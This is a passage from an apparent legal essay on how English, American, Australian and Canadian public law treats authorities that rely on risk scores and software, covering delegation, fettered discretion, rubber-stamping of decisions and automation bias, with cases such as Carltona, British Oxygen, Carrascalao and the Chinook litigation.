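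This is known as the Carltona principle. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, an essay of 2020, points out that it does not involve delegation at all. The official is the minister's "alter ego", so the official's decision is legally the minister's own, and the minister need not supervise it as closely as a delegated one. Judges later extended the principle to agencies that run benefits and motorways for a department. It does not cover other ministers or independent office-holders, and Butler finds serious doubt about whether it could cover private contractors. (Councils have separate statutory powers to let their officers act for them.)

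In November 2025, Sales said that nobody should assume that the principle also covers software, or that a statute allowing an authority to delegate to people also allows it to "delegate" to a machine. The authority must first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. Sales thought this might not be a significant issue where an active official uses AI as an aid. He was more concerned about systems that decide individual cases alone, or are supervised by someone who takes no part in the decisions.

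In *Oladehinde* (1990), a deportation case, the House of Lords said that the decision must be taken by "a person of suitable seniority" for whom the Home Secretary accepts responsibility. Software has no seniority, and no manager can question or discipline it, so there is good reason to be cautious about letting it decide. One could reply that ministers already accept responsibility for calculators and databases, and could do the same for a model. Illingworth would allow this only if the minister was satisfied that the machine's decisions could be rationally explained and shown to be fair. A department that had bought a model with secret weights would find that condition hard to meet.

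### Butler's case against relying on the rule

Butler argues that the rule suits algorithms badly because judges focus on the final decision, while much of the important discretion is exercised earlier, in choosing the training data, the method and the acceptable mix of errors. Suppose two councils automate the same benefit. In one, senior officers choose the data, the weights and the cut-off in public, and the software then issues decisions that nobody checks. The other buys a secret model and has a junior officer approve each result. The first council is at greater risk under the rule, although its officers have kept far more control over how the council's power is used.

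Butler also objects that courts treat delegation as all or nothing. If one person could not take every decision under a power, courts conclude that the whole power can be delegated. But a senior official could personally make the few design choices that shape a model.

The Conservators of the River Cam had the power to prosecute people for breaking river by-laws, but left prosecutions to their river manager. In *Noon v Matthews* (2014), the High Court held that they could not hand over the power completely. They had to set the policy themselves, and had done so by deciding to pursue unlawful punt operators. The manager could then decide whom to prosecute. If courts applied this reasoning to scoring, senior officials would have to set the cut-off, and junior staff or perhaps even software could apply it.

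Butler doubts that they will. Higher courts have not adopted the approach, and it would require judges to decide which choices are important enough to keep. One judge called a similar distinction "impossibly vague". In *Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court accepted that the seriousness of a decision is relevant, but relied mainly on the wording of the statute to hold that a minister had to consider an internment order personally. *Skinner* (1968), on the approval of breath-testing equipment, is also an awkward precedent. An inaccurate device could lead police to arrest sober drivers or release drunk ones, yet the Court of Appeal held that the minister did not have to approve it personally. It is hard to see why an official could approve a breathalyser but not a scoring model.

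This is persuasive as a description of English case law. Butler concludes that authorities may need legislation, better procurement and more in-house expertise. But *Skinner* is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the official who approved the breathalyser worked in government and answered to the minister. The case gives no basis for thinking that the minister could have let the manufacturer set the legal alcohol limit.

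### Private help for American agencies

Since the 1930s, American courts have considered how far a public body may rely on a private one. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the Constitution bars the federal government from letting private bodies govern. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a replacement law that let boards of coal companies only propose prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change.

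The most recent test was the US Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs to subsidise phone and internet services for schools, libraries, rural areas and people on low incomes. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue, and every carrier owes the resulting percentage of its revenue. A private non-profit company adds up the carriers' revenue estimates and projects the expenses.

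For the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2%, so a carrier expecting $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. If the company had projected expenses 10% higher, the rate would have been about 27.7%, and the carrier would have owed another $252,000. What others had to pay thus depended almost mechanically on a private projection, as a risk band depends on a score.

In the Fifth Circuit's *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), nine of the 16 appeal judges complained that the company set the rate "subject only to FCC's rubber stamp". They said the FCC had no documented process for checking the company's work and had never made a substantive change before the lawsuit. The FCC claimed to have made three changes, but one only rounded a figure for carriers' computers, and the FCC had not initiated the other two. If the FCC did nothing for 14 days after publishing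 the figures, they counted as approved under its own rules. The judges compared this to letting Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, set the defence budget unless Congress intervened.

The court held that private help is lawful only if officials have the final say, actually exercise it, and closely supervise the private body. It ruled that the FCC's reliance on the company, combined with Congress's vague instructions to the FCC, violated the Constitution. It did not strike down the scheme on the first ground alone.

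The US Supreme Court reversed the ruling by six votes to three in June 2025. Justice Kagan wrote that the FCC reviewed the projections before it published the rate, and that the 14 days gave it a last chance to change its mind. Even if the FCC rubber-stamped the figures, she wrote, it was enough that they could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Few changes might mean that nobody at the FCC was paying attention, that staff had settled disagreements informally before publication, or that the company's task was so narrow that there was little to dispute.

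The opinion is right that an approval rate is ambiguous, and the same is true of the rate at which benefits officers agree with a tool's flags, even when they agree with nearly all of them. But a court could address that ambiguity by asking what the agency did when a projection was wrong, and the majority decided it did not need that information.

This ruling offers limited reassurance to an authority that buys a risk score. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy, must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear, and has to publish its projections with supporting documents. Anyone it wrongs can have the FCC consider the matter afresh. The maker of a commercial score, by contrast, typically controls its own budget, chooses what to predict and keeps the weights secret. The majority said that agency approval is sufficient "in such schemes", so one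 could argue that it is not sufficient when the private body answers to nobody in government.

### Does following a score hand over the power?

The claimant's argument can now be broken into steps.

1. The law gives a power to the authority and does not let it pass the power on.
2. The score settles how the authority uses the power.
3. Anyone who settles how an authority uses a power is exercising it.
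4. The maker settles the score.

Therefore the maker is exercising the authority's power, which is unlawful.

The opening premise is usually true, but a legislature can make an exception. In 1952 Parliament required councils to keep children out of unsuitable films and allowed "such other body as may be specified in the licence" to decide which films were unsuitable. Everyone understood that wording to include the film board. A statute could authorise an outside risk score in the same way.

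Whether the score decides anything depends on which power the claimant means. In the invented example of 1,000 benefit claimants, the score and the looser cut-off could determine which 250 people receive a demand for documents, but careful officers would still decide who loses the benefit.

The third premise is the doubtful one. A laboratory that measures a driver's blood alcohol may settle whether the driver is over the limit, but it does not convict the driver. It supplies a fact, and the law has already set the limit and the consequences of exceeding it. Similarly, the FCC's rules had already set the American fund's programmes and formula, so the company had numbers to estimate and little else to decide.

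A finding of fact can be wrong. Butler recounts how the Home Office asked ETS, the provider of an English test for visa applicants, to identify people who had sent a stand-in to take it. ETS used voice recognition and flagged 97% of 58,000 results, and the Home Office relied on those flags to withdraw thousands of student visas. Whether someone else sat a test is a question of fact, so ETS could answer it without exercising any power over visas. The problem for students who had sat the test themselves was that the Home Office believed an implausible answer, which the rule against delegation does little to address.

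A risk score is less like a fact than either of these examples. The legal question is whether this claimant's information is correct, but the maker has chosen to estimate how closely the claim resembles past cases of fraud. The estimate also cannot be checked against a single person. If a score means a 28% chance of overpayment, it is accurate when about 28 in every 100 people with that score have been overpaid, but nobody can tell from the score which 28 they are. Even so, a maker who only supplies the estimate has not decided what should happen to anyone.

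Setting the cut-off, by contrast, means weighing needless reviews against missed overpayments, which is a policy choice the law gave to the authority. If the maker sets the cut-off and the authority does not know what trade-off it is accepting, the maker is exercising part of the authority's power. This is the best version of the delegation argument, and *Noon v Matthews* offers some support for it.

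An authority has a fairly easy defence if it approves the cut-off itself. Cherwell's audit committee approves the council's scheme every year, and under *Blackburn* or the American ruling that would probably be enough to keep the power with the council. But the report to that committee contained no error rate. Members who do not know how many people a tool wrongly flags can hardly have chosen that number, although a court would more naturally call this a failure to inquire than a delegation.

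If an authority defends itself by saying the decision was its own, it cannot then blame the score's maker for that decision. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* likewise says that using a system supplied by a private company does not displace the authority's accountability.

If a court did accept the argument about the cut-off, *Barnard* suggests that all 250 demands for documents could be void, including those sent to the 70 people whom the authority had overpaid. The woman whose benefit an officer stopped by mistake might gain less than she expected. She could challenge the demand, but the officer read her papers, however badly, before signing the order stopping her benefit, so that order was the officer's own decision.

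## Fettered discretion: when a cut-off replaces judgment on the individual case

An authority that chooses its own cut-off has a good defence to a claim that it delegated the decision, but it can still act unlawfully if it applies the cut-off to everybody without exception. English lawyers call this fettering a discretion, and it concerns how the authority decides rather than who decides. A council could build its own model, set the cut-off in public and have its own staff sign every letter, and still fetter its discretion if those staff could never depart from the score. A policy can both delegate a decision and fetter a discretion, as in *Lavender*, where the housing minister always gave way to another minister's objection.

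An authority that "may" do something under a statute has to consider whether to do it in each case. But an authority with thousands of cases cannot think each one through from scratch, and applicants could hardly predict the results if it tried. The courts have therefore had to decide how firm an authority's policy may be.

### The £25 rule

The leading case is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A 1966 statute allowed the Board of Trade to pay businesses a grant, normally 20% of the cost of new machinery. The Board decided to pay nothing for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so the rule could cost it £800,000 or more. The company argued that the Board had no right to bind itself in advance.

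The company lost on this point. Lord Reid saw little difference between a policy and a rule, and did not object to a precise one as long as the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The authority did not have to hold a hearing. It was enough that officials had carefully considered the company's arguments before rejecting them.

Another of the judges, Viscount Dilhorne, doubted whether it made sense to consider applications that were bound to fail under the policy. His doubt was reasonable for gas cylinders, because nothing a company said could raise the price of a £20 cylinder to the £25 limit. A risk score, however, is only an estimate, and the claimant will often have relevant information that the model lacks. An authority using a score therefore has more to hear from claimants than the Board had from companies when it applied its price limit.

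In the example of the thousand claimants, the woman whom the looser cut-off wrongly flagged might say that she sent her payslips last month, and the officer handling her file could deal with that. If she said instead that the cut-off catches far too many people, only whoever sets it could do anything about it. Lord Reid thought that authorities should sometimes listen to arguments for changing a policy too. If the maker fixes the cut-off and refuses to move it, the authority cannot act on those arguments even if it listens to them.

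The housing benefit scheme that let officers raise a risk score but not lower it looks doubtful under this test. A council could reply that its demand for evidence gives the claimant a chance to say something new. That is a fair reply if the only question is whether to pay the benefit, but it does not help a claimant who has a good reason why the council should not demand the evidence.

### Points that become a care budget

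English councils have long used points to set budgets for disabled people's care. Under a resource allocation system, a council gives points for each of a person's needs, adds them up and looks up the total in a table to find a sum of money. Cambridgeshire built its table from the budgets of 260 people who already received payments. One point was worth £455 a year and the maximum of 55 points was worth about £61,000, so a person with 55 points got more than twice as much per point as a person with one.

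In the High Court case *Savva, R (on the application of) v Royal Borough of Kensington* (2010), the claimant was a 70-year-old woman who had survived a stroke and could not leave her basement flat alone. Consultants had developed the borough's system, which based each person's sum on how their score ranked against other people's. A panel of two managers then set the weekly budget.

| | July 2009 assessment | November 2009 assessment |
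|---|---|---|
| Points | 16 | 28 |
| Sum from the system | £82.91 | £112.21 |
| Sum after adjustment | £132.56 | £142.02 |
| Final weekly budget | £170.45 | £170.45 |

Mrs Savva argued that the system put an unlawful cap on her budget. The judge disagreed, because the panel had used the figure as a starting point and had raised it when it thought it was too low to cover help with her meals. The council's barrister accepted that there would be a persuasive argument against relying on the system alone. The Court of Appeal also upheld the method. According to LAG's *R (Savva) v Kensington & Chelsea RLBC*, a legal publisher's summary of the appeal, a council must adjust the figure to the person's needs and give adequate reasons for the result.

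The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012) explained what a council must do once it has a starting point. KM was a 26-year-old man, born without eyes, who needed help with most of daily life. He scored 62 points, seven more than the table covered, so the council used a second calculator to add a supplement. It offered him £85,000 a year, and he wanted £120,000. Lord Wilson held that the council could use both tools as long as it then costed the services KM needed in reasonable detail and judged whether the figure was too high, too low or about right. The council had made a rough check of this kind, working out that 14 hours of paid care a day would cost £75,000, which left £10,000 for activities.

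People with ordinary needs also depend on this check. *Resource Allocation Systems* (Garlick, 2011) describes a contingency allowance that takes about 20% off the sample's care costs before the council draws up its table. If care for people with a certain score costs £200 a week, the table's suggested sum will be about £160. A council that always paid the suggested sum would therefore underpay the typical person.

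Neither case was strictly about fettering. Once a council accepts that it must meet a disabled person's needs, it has an absolute duty to do so, and an official who followed the table blindly could breach that duty. An authority with a real discretion has more freedom in how it decides. But the idea of a starting point still applies, so an official may begin with the score but must then consider something else as well.

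### Reasons for the final figure

Mrs Savva's points rose by three-quarters between July and November, yet her budget stayed exactly the same. In its letter, the council said only that the panel had decided to leave it unchanged. She could not tell whether the panel had thought hard about her meals or worked backwards to the July figure. The panel's chair did not explain until the litigation that the July budget had been generous. She won on this point. The Court of Appeal said that, in her case, it would have been enough to list the services, the time assumed for each and the hourly cost.

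Cambridgeshire did worse with KM. Its calculations assumed that he needed 14 hours of paid care a day and got no help from his family, but it never told him that it accepted neither assumption. His solicitors wrote letters for five months before it explained how it had reached £85,000. Lord Wilson said it should also have shown KM its own estimate of what his carers would cost. But the court refused to set the decision aside, because the council's evidence had since supplied the missing explanation and any error had probably been in KM's favour. A council that owes someone reasons can therefore give them only after the person sues and still win, which leaves authorities little incentive to explain a score at the start.

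### Exceptions that the software leaves out

Anyone who reads a written policy can see whether it allows exceptions, but software can remove them without anybody writing a rule. Suppose that 60 of the 250 flagged claimants have already sent their documents, and that the officer's screen opens with "request documents" selected. Accepting this takes a minute. To cancel the request, the officer must write a justification, choose a reason from a list that does not include "already received", and wait for a manager's approval, which takes 20 minutes in total. Sending the 60 unnecessary requests therefore takes one hour, while cancelling them takes 20. The authority's policy may allow officers complete freedom, but few will have the extra 19 hours needed to cancel the requests.

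An authority can reasonably ask officers to explain why they departed from a score, since they might otherwise favour people they like. This requirement fetters their discretion when the form is so narrow, or the work so heavy, that an officer cannot act on new information. Canadian visa applicants have made a related complaint about Chinook, a tool for processing applications in bulk, though they argued that officers had not really made the decisions.

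The US Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) structures how officials reason, though it does not score anyone. Examiners must use it for first decisions on disability claims. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, explains that the examiner works through five legal steps on a series of screens with required fields, and eCAT then produces the official explanation of the decision. Judges later review that explanation. If the software has no place for a particular line of reasoning, a judge cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option.

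Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, reports that in version 9.0 of eCAT the agency stopped examiners from using one of its vocational rules to direct a decision, by changing the software and not the regulation. This may not have fettered their discretion. The aim was to stop examiners from using the rule inadvertently, so the change may only have prevented a legal mistake, which no official has discretion to make. Talbert also gives no figures for its effect. A better example is Immigration and Customs Enforcement's removal of "release" from the recommendations that its risk tool could make about detained migrants. Talbert cites an estimate that this cut releases by half.

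Talbert argues that American agencies may have to give public notice and invite comments before they make such changes, as they must for other binding rules. This would make the choice public. But an agency can consult the public and still adopt a rigid rule, and under English law the rigidity itself is grounds for objection.

### Louisiana's parole score

The rule against fettering discretion does not apply where the legislature has removed the discretion. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which became Act 11, the parole board can grant parole only to prisoners with a "low-risk level designation". The designation must come from a validated risk instrument that the state's corrections secretary has approved. The Act does not specify the instrument or the cut-off.

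The instrument is TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), which the corrections department built with researchers at Louisiana State University using a $1.75 million federal grant. A 2025 investigation by Verite News and ProPublica found that it relies mostly on facts a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. It takes no account of what prisoners have done to reform. Experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to rule out large parts of its prison population automatically.

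A low-risk rating already mattered before 2024. Justia's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017) lists it as a condition of one route to parole, and it was also among the conditions for paroling some prisoners on two votes out of three. A prisoner with a moderate rating could still get parole if the panel voted unanimously, as Alonzo Allen did in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addiction, a board member asked whether the risk instrument might be wrong, and the board released him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

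Calvin Alexander had the same rating and a similar criminal history. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and he had a clean disciplinary record. His hearing was set for September 2024, but two months before it, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible. TIGER could have been as wrong about him as about Allen, but the board could no longer consider whether it was.

Even before the Act, some board members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high rating. Louisiana law now requires them to refuse, though in England the practice would have been a good example of fettering.

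The Act's effect is hard to separate from other changes. According to a January 2026 analysis by ProPublica, the board held 1,785 hearings and paroled 858 people in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office. In the two years after, it held 714 hearings and paroled 185 people. At the earlier parole rate, the board would have paroled about 343 people in 714 hearings, so the drop in hearings accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall in paroles. TIGER explains only some of that drop in hearings. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores in the first four and a half months, but the Act also requires three years without a major disciplinary offence, up from one, and the board's director says that reforms in 2017 had caused a temporary surge in hearings.

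The rule now matters mainly for older crimes, because people who committed offences on or after 1 August 2024 cannot get parole, with a few exceptions (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest, Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024). The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) changed other parole conditions but kept the low-risk requirement. It also created a separate route, which doesn't mention a score, for foreign prisoners whom the federal government will deport. In May 2026, Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara's *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* still described the board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm.

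### Who answers for a cut-off in a statute

The parole board cannot justify the bar on moderate-risk prisoners, because legislators chose it. Keith Jones, a former board member, asked, "Why have a parole board?" The legislators answer to voters, but people serving felony sentences cannot vote. The Act's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, defended the bar as a way to stop unrealistic applications from crowding out deserving ones. But the number of cases before the board had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

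Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, says its purpose was to find the prisoners who most needed counselling, treatment and job training. Rating someone too high for that purpose wastes a place on a course, but when the score determines parole eligibility, the same error can add years to their time in prison. A cut-off that is sensible for assigning courses may therefore be far too strict for parole.

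The corrections secretary still has discretion over which instrument to approve. The Act requires the instrument to be "validated" but does not specify for what purpose. A prisoner could argue that evidence about who needs treatment does not validate a tool for refusing parole. An English court would at least expect the secretary to listen to that argument, though a Louisiana court might not.

Prisoners could also challenge the Act itself. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment after the crime, and several legal scholars told ProPublica that the Act may do so. Under *Garner v. Jones* (2000), a new parole rule breaches this ban if it creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. Alexander would have a strong case, since he lost his September hearing with about five years left to serve and cannot get another while his rating is moderate. But a win on this ground would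 not require anyone to show that TIGER works, and TIGER could still be used for future crimes.

### The case for consistency

Louisiana also provides some of the best evidence for firm rules. The board assigns members to panels at random, and one vote against parole is enough to block it. Two of the governor's appointees voted for parole in about 21% of their cases, while the chair did so nearly twice as often. Two prisoners with identical records could therefore get different decisions from different panels, whereas TIGER would at least give them the same score.

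Sales counts consistency between cases as a real benefit of automation, because an official who handles immigration or welfare cases cannot compare each decision with all the earlier ones. In KM's case, Cambridgeshire also relied on equity between all its disabled clients, and did not plead a shortage of money.

Courts also hold authorities to their own policies. In *Mandalia* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the Home Office because it had refused a student's visa application without first asking for missing bank statements, although its internal instructions required it to ask. Sales notes that equal treatment is not a free-standing principle in English law, but that people can sometimes insist on a decision that follows the published or internal policy. A claimant in the low-risk band might therefore have a case if an officer ignored the council's policy and demanded full evidence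 from her on a whim.

This fits with *British Oxygen*. An authority needs a good reason to depart from its policy, and it must be willing to hear one. It can also write down the common exceptions and apply them consistently. For example, a council could tell its officers to cancel any request for documents already on file, and leave them free to deal with unforeseen circumstances.

How much consistency a score provides depends on which differences between people should count. TIGER rated Allen and Alexander alike because their pasts were alike. If a prisoner's conduct since the crime also matters, a man who spent ten years overcoming an addiction is a different case from one who did not try, even if their scores are the same. Act 11 requires a clean record and some classes, but they cannot make up for a moderate rating. Prisoners with a low rating still need a unanimous vote from a randomly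 chosen panel, so the Act has made some refusals more consistent but not releases.

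## Rubber-stamping: how a court tells whether the official really decided

Rubber-stamping is when the right official signs whatever the score suggests without giving the case real thought. An authority can act unlawfully in this way even if it keeps its power to decide and allows exceptions to its cut-off.

Rubber-stamping differs from deciding badly. In the example of the thousand claimants, the officer who misread the woman's papers before stopping her benefit made a mistake, but did at least read them. A colleague who stopped it without opening the file would have rubber-stamped the flag, even if the authority had overpaid the woman. Both officers would sign the same order, so a court needs other evidence of what happened before the signature.

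### The Secretary of Agriculture and the stockyards

An American statute let the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for agents who bought and sold livestock, but only after a "full hearing". Agents at the Kansas City stockyards brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had signed an order on their fees without hearing or reading the evidence or the arguments. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if only an assistant had considered the evidence and arguments. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes. Staff could sift and analyse the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it himself. His account of the procedure in the order did not settle whether he had done so.

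The Secretary testified at the trial that followed. According to the US Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938), he had dipped into thousands of pages of testimony to get the gist, read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and discussed the proposed findings with the officials who wrote them. He then changed a few rates and signed. The agents' lawyers objected that he had only reacted to other people's findings. They accepted that staff could analyse the evidence, but said that where it supported two conclusions, staff had to show him both sides and let him choose. A risk score on its own would fail that standard, because it gives the official one number and none of the evidence against it.

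The court struck down the order because the officials who wrote the findings had also run the government's case, and the agents had no chance to answer those findings before the Secretary signed. It did not decide whether the Secretary had thought hard enough, and it agreed with the government that judges should not probe his mental processes if he had given the hearing that the law required.

The dispute returned to the US Supreme Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), where Justice Frankfurter wrote that the trial court should not have let lawyers question the Secretary about how he reached his decision, just as they could not question a judge. In *Overton Park* (1971), the court said such questions could be allowed after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or where officials had recorded no formal findings. American law therefore requires officials to consider the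 case personally, but usually stops claimants from questioning them about whether they did.

### Seven hundred pages in 43 minutes

Australian judges have avoided this difficulty by working out how much time the decision-maker had. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a heritage statute required a minister to consider a report, and the representations attached to it, before protecting an Aboriginal site. The Federal Court of Australia said that considering a document takes "an active intellectual process". Justice Burchett added that the minister could have help finding out what the documents contained, but could not "simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". A risk score is such an assessment, and it leaves out the facts behind it.

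The Federal Court of Australia also applied the test in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). The immigration minister had cancelled the visas of Mr Taulahi and Mr Carrascalao, who had past links to motorcycle gangs and had lived in Australia for about 25 and 41 years. At 4.15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court set both decisions aside and ordered the men's immediate release. The minister cancelled the visas again that evening, while both men were still in detention. Only he could exercise the power he used, and the men had no right to a hearing first.

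| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.37 pm | The department emails the Carrascalao file, about 370 pages, to the minister's office |
| 7.43 pm | It emails the Taulahi file, about 330 pages |
| 8.08 pm | It sends a corrected version of the Carrascalao papers |
| 8.18 pm | The minister cancels Mr Taulahi's visa |
| 8.25 pm | The minister cancels Mr Carrascalao's visa |

The judges allowed five minutes for printing and calculated that the minister had at most 43 minutes for both cases. If he dealt with the Taulahi file as soon as it arrived, he had 30 minutes for it and 13 for the other. Reading all 700 pages in 43 minutes would have meant spending less than four seconds on each page.

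That comparison is too harsh, because the minister could rely on accurate summaries by his staff, and he had considered both men's cases seven or eight months earlier. But the department's two submissions and the two draft statements of reasons alone came to 41 pages. He had about a minute per page, which left almost no time for the attachments, which the department had told him to consider, or for weighing the men's family ties against the national interest. The court held this was not enough time and set the decisions aside.

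The minister had signed statements saying that he had given "full consideration to all of the information before me". The judges accepted that he might have believed this, but did not treat the statements as decisive. They were more confident in their conclusion because neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence.

Mr Carrascalao also claimed that the minister had paid only lip service to a short set of representations from his lawyer. The court rejected this claim because the shortage of time, although it showed that the minister had not properly considered the file as a whole, did not show that he had neglected such a small part of it.

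### Eleven minutes, and fifteen months of unchanged drafts

The time an official had to decide is harder to establish when nobody knows when the official started. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), staff put about 130 pages on the minister's desk at 9.16 am. At 10.14 his office learned that a court had quashed his earlier decision to cancel Mr Chetcuti's visa, and at 10.25 he signed a new one. He had 69 minutes if he started reading at once, but 11 if he started after the news arrived. The minister's lawyers conceded that 11 minutes would have been too short. The first judge, who had needed more than 20 minutes to read a single attachment, nevertheless ruled that Mr Chetcuti had not proved the later start.

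The appeal court inferred that the minister had not started considering the papers until the earlier decision was set aside. The papers recorded an agreement that he would wait until then, and the government did not call as a witness the liaison officer who could probably have said when he began. The minister had also signed a statement that he had considered all the information provided by Mr Chetcuti or on his behalf. There was none, because nobody had told Mr Chetcuti that a new decision was coming. If the minister had read the papers properly, he would probably have noticed the error.

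In the Federal Court of Australia's *Folau v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the claimant relied instead on a pattern in the minister's decisions. For about 15 months, the minister had signed his department's draft reasons without changing a word in every case where he personally refused or cancelled a visa on character grounds. The court treated these facts as admitted because the minister's lawyers had failed to dispute a formal list of them. Mr Folau argued that two people would hardly ever weigh so many considerations identically, so the minister must have been adopting the drafts without exercising his own judgment.

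Two of the judges called the practice a cause for concern and said that a minister may not merely rubber-stamp the department's reasons. Mr Folau still lost, because the minister had received all the relevant papers and signed a statement that the reasons were his own. The practice did not prove that the minister had ignored Mr Folau's file.

The pattern was also weaker evidence than it looks. The admission covered only cases in which the minister refused or cancelled a visa. If he had decided against cancelling in a third of the files that reached him, he would have had no reason to sign the drafts prepared for those files, and the count would have missed his disagreements. An agreement rate for risk scores can have the same flaw if the authority counts only cases in which it acted.

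### The presumption that officials considered everything

Courts presume that an official considered all the evidence in the file. In the Federal Court of Canada's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Battista explained that officials would otherwise have to list and analyse every piece of evidence in every decision. The claimant must therefore show that the official missed something important, which should not be hard if the evidence was central to the case and the reasons do not address it. Australian claimants also bear the burden of proof, and under *Carrascalao* a court needs clear evidence to find that a minister did not really consider a case.

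The presumption is reasonable for most decisions, but it is harder to rebut for a junior officer than for a minister. The Australian claimants could use emails in which staff tracked the minister's papers almost minute by minute, but nobody writes such emails about a benefits officer working through a list of flagged claims.

Less thought may also be enough for a less serious decision. The judges in *Carrascalao* stressed the consequences for the men's families and the lack of a hearing. An officer may need only a minute to properly consider whether to ask a claimant for another payslip, but would need longer to consider whether to stop her benefit.

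### Canada's Chinook cases

Canada's immigration department developed Chinook, an Excel-based tool, in 2018 to deal with a growing number of applications for temporary visas and permits. One part displays information from the department's main case system, such as age and marital status, in columns. Another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt. Chinook does not score applicants or recommend a result, but litigation over it is still relevant to risk scores because applicants argued that officers using it had not really considered their cases.

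Karas and Asadi (2026) review the main rulings in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that artificial intelligence had helped make the decision through Chinook. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything.

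Other applicants did better by challenging the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), most of the officer's notes were stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical, but did not object to stock phrases as such. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had not properly answered the applicant's explanation of her study plan. The judge warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if Chinook gives an officer a truncated view of the application, but did not find that the tool had caused the officer's failure in this case. Karas and Asadi's July 2026 survey ends with *Mehrara*, which they see as confirming this approach.

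Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian chemical engineer, wanted to take a master's degree in management in Canada and bring her son. Her production business had closed during the pandemic, and she said the course would help her run a new one. The officer refused her application, doubting that she would go home and that her study plan made sense. According to the file, the officer had used Chinook.

Mehrara and her son argued that the software had fettered the officer's discretion. They pointed out that the officer had not produced the user manuals and that her written statement resembled another officer's. They also estimated how little time she could have spent on their applications. Justice Battista called the claim speculative. The missing manuals did not show that she was unable to decide independently, and lawyers might have suggested the similar wording. The time estimate relied on untested assumptions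 that the government disputed. In *Carrascalao*, by contrast, the judges had the times of the emails and of the minister's signatures.

Mehrara nevertheless won, because the officer's reasons did not fit the evidence. The officer had not explained why travelling with her son, while her husband stayed in Iran, would make her less likely to return, or why someone who wanted to run a business should not study management. The judge ordered a different officer to decide again, without needing to find out what the first officer had been thinking or what part Chinook had played.

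### What the department deleted

At the end of each day, the department deleted everything that Chinook had generated. The applicants said the court could not review the refusal without the officer's working notes, any risk indicators, and the spreadsheet she had used. Justice Battista disagreed, because the notes were temporary reminders that the final reasons replaced, and the main case system held everything else in the spreadsheet.

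The risk indicators are the closest thing in the case to a risk score. A separate program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, scans applications for patterns that past data link to fraud and other problems. A risk assessment officer decides whether to investigate, and approved indicators can appear in Chinook. The main system showed none for Mehrara, and the visa officer said under cross-examination that she did not know what risk indicators were. Her answer helped the government, because she could not have relied on indicators she did not know about, but it also raises doubts about how well the department explains its tools to the people who use them.

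The judge warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly when a file contains risk indicators. The main system would still show that the tool had flagged the applicant, but the officer's notes about the flag would be lost, and without a saved screen it would be hard to tell how prominently Chinook had displayed the flag. The court expects applicants to prove that the software affected the decision, even though the department destroys some of the material that might prove it.

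*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the public law blog Administrative Law Matters, concludes that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such tools. It suggests that critics use access-to-information requests and press for new legislation instead. Those steps may produce more information about the software in general, but *Mehrara* also shows that an applicant can win without any.

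Another weakness of judging decisions by their written reasons is that it catches careless officers only if their carelessness shows in those reasons. Stock phrases often fit the evidence badly, which can expose the officer, but software that drafted fluent reasons for each applicant could hide that the officer had never read the application.

### How automation bias fits the grounds of review

Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that English law already has suitable grounds for challenging officials who trust a computer too much, although courts had not yet used them for this purpose. Each ground covers a different mistake that a benefits officer might make:

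- An officer who looks only at the score may fail to consider something relevant, such as payslips in the file.
- An officer who uses a score for a purpose it was not designed for may rely on something irrelevant or make an error of fact. Treating a predicted change of circumstances as a suspicion of fraud would be an example.
- An officer who follows every score without reflection may fetter the authority's discretion, even if no written rule requires it.
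- An officer who relies on the score instead of finding out the facts may breach the duty to inquire.

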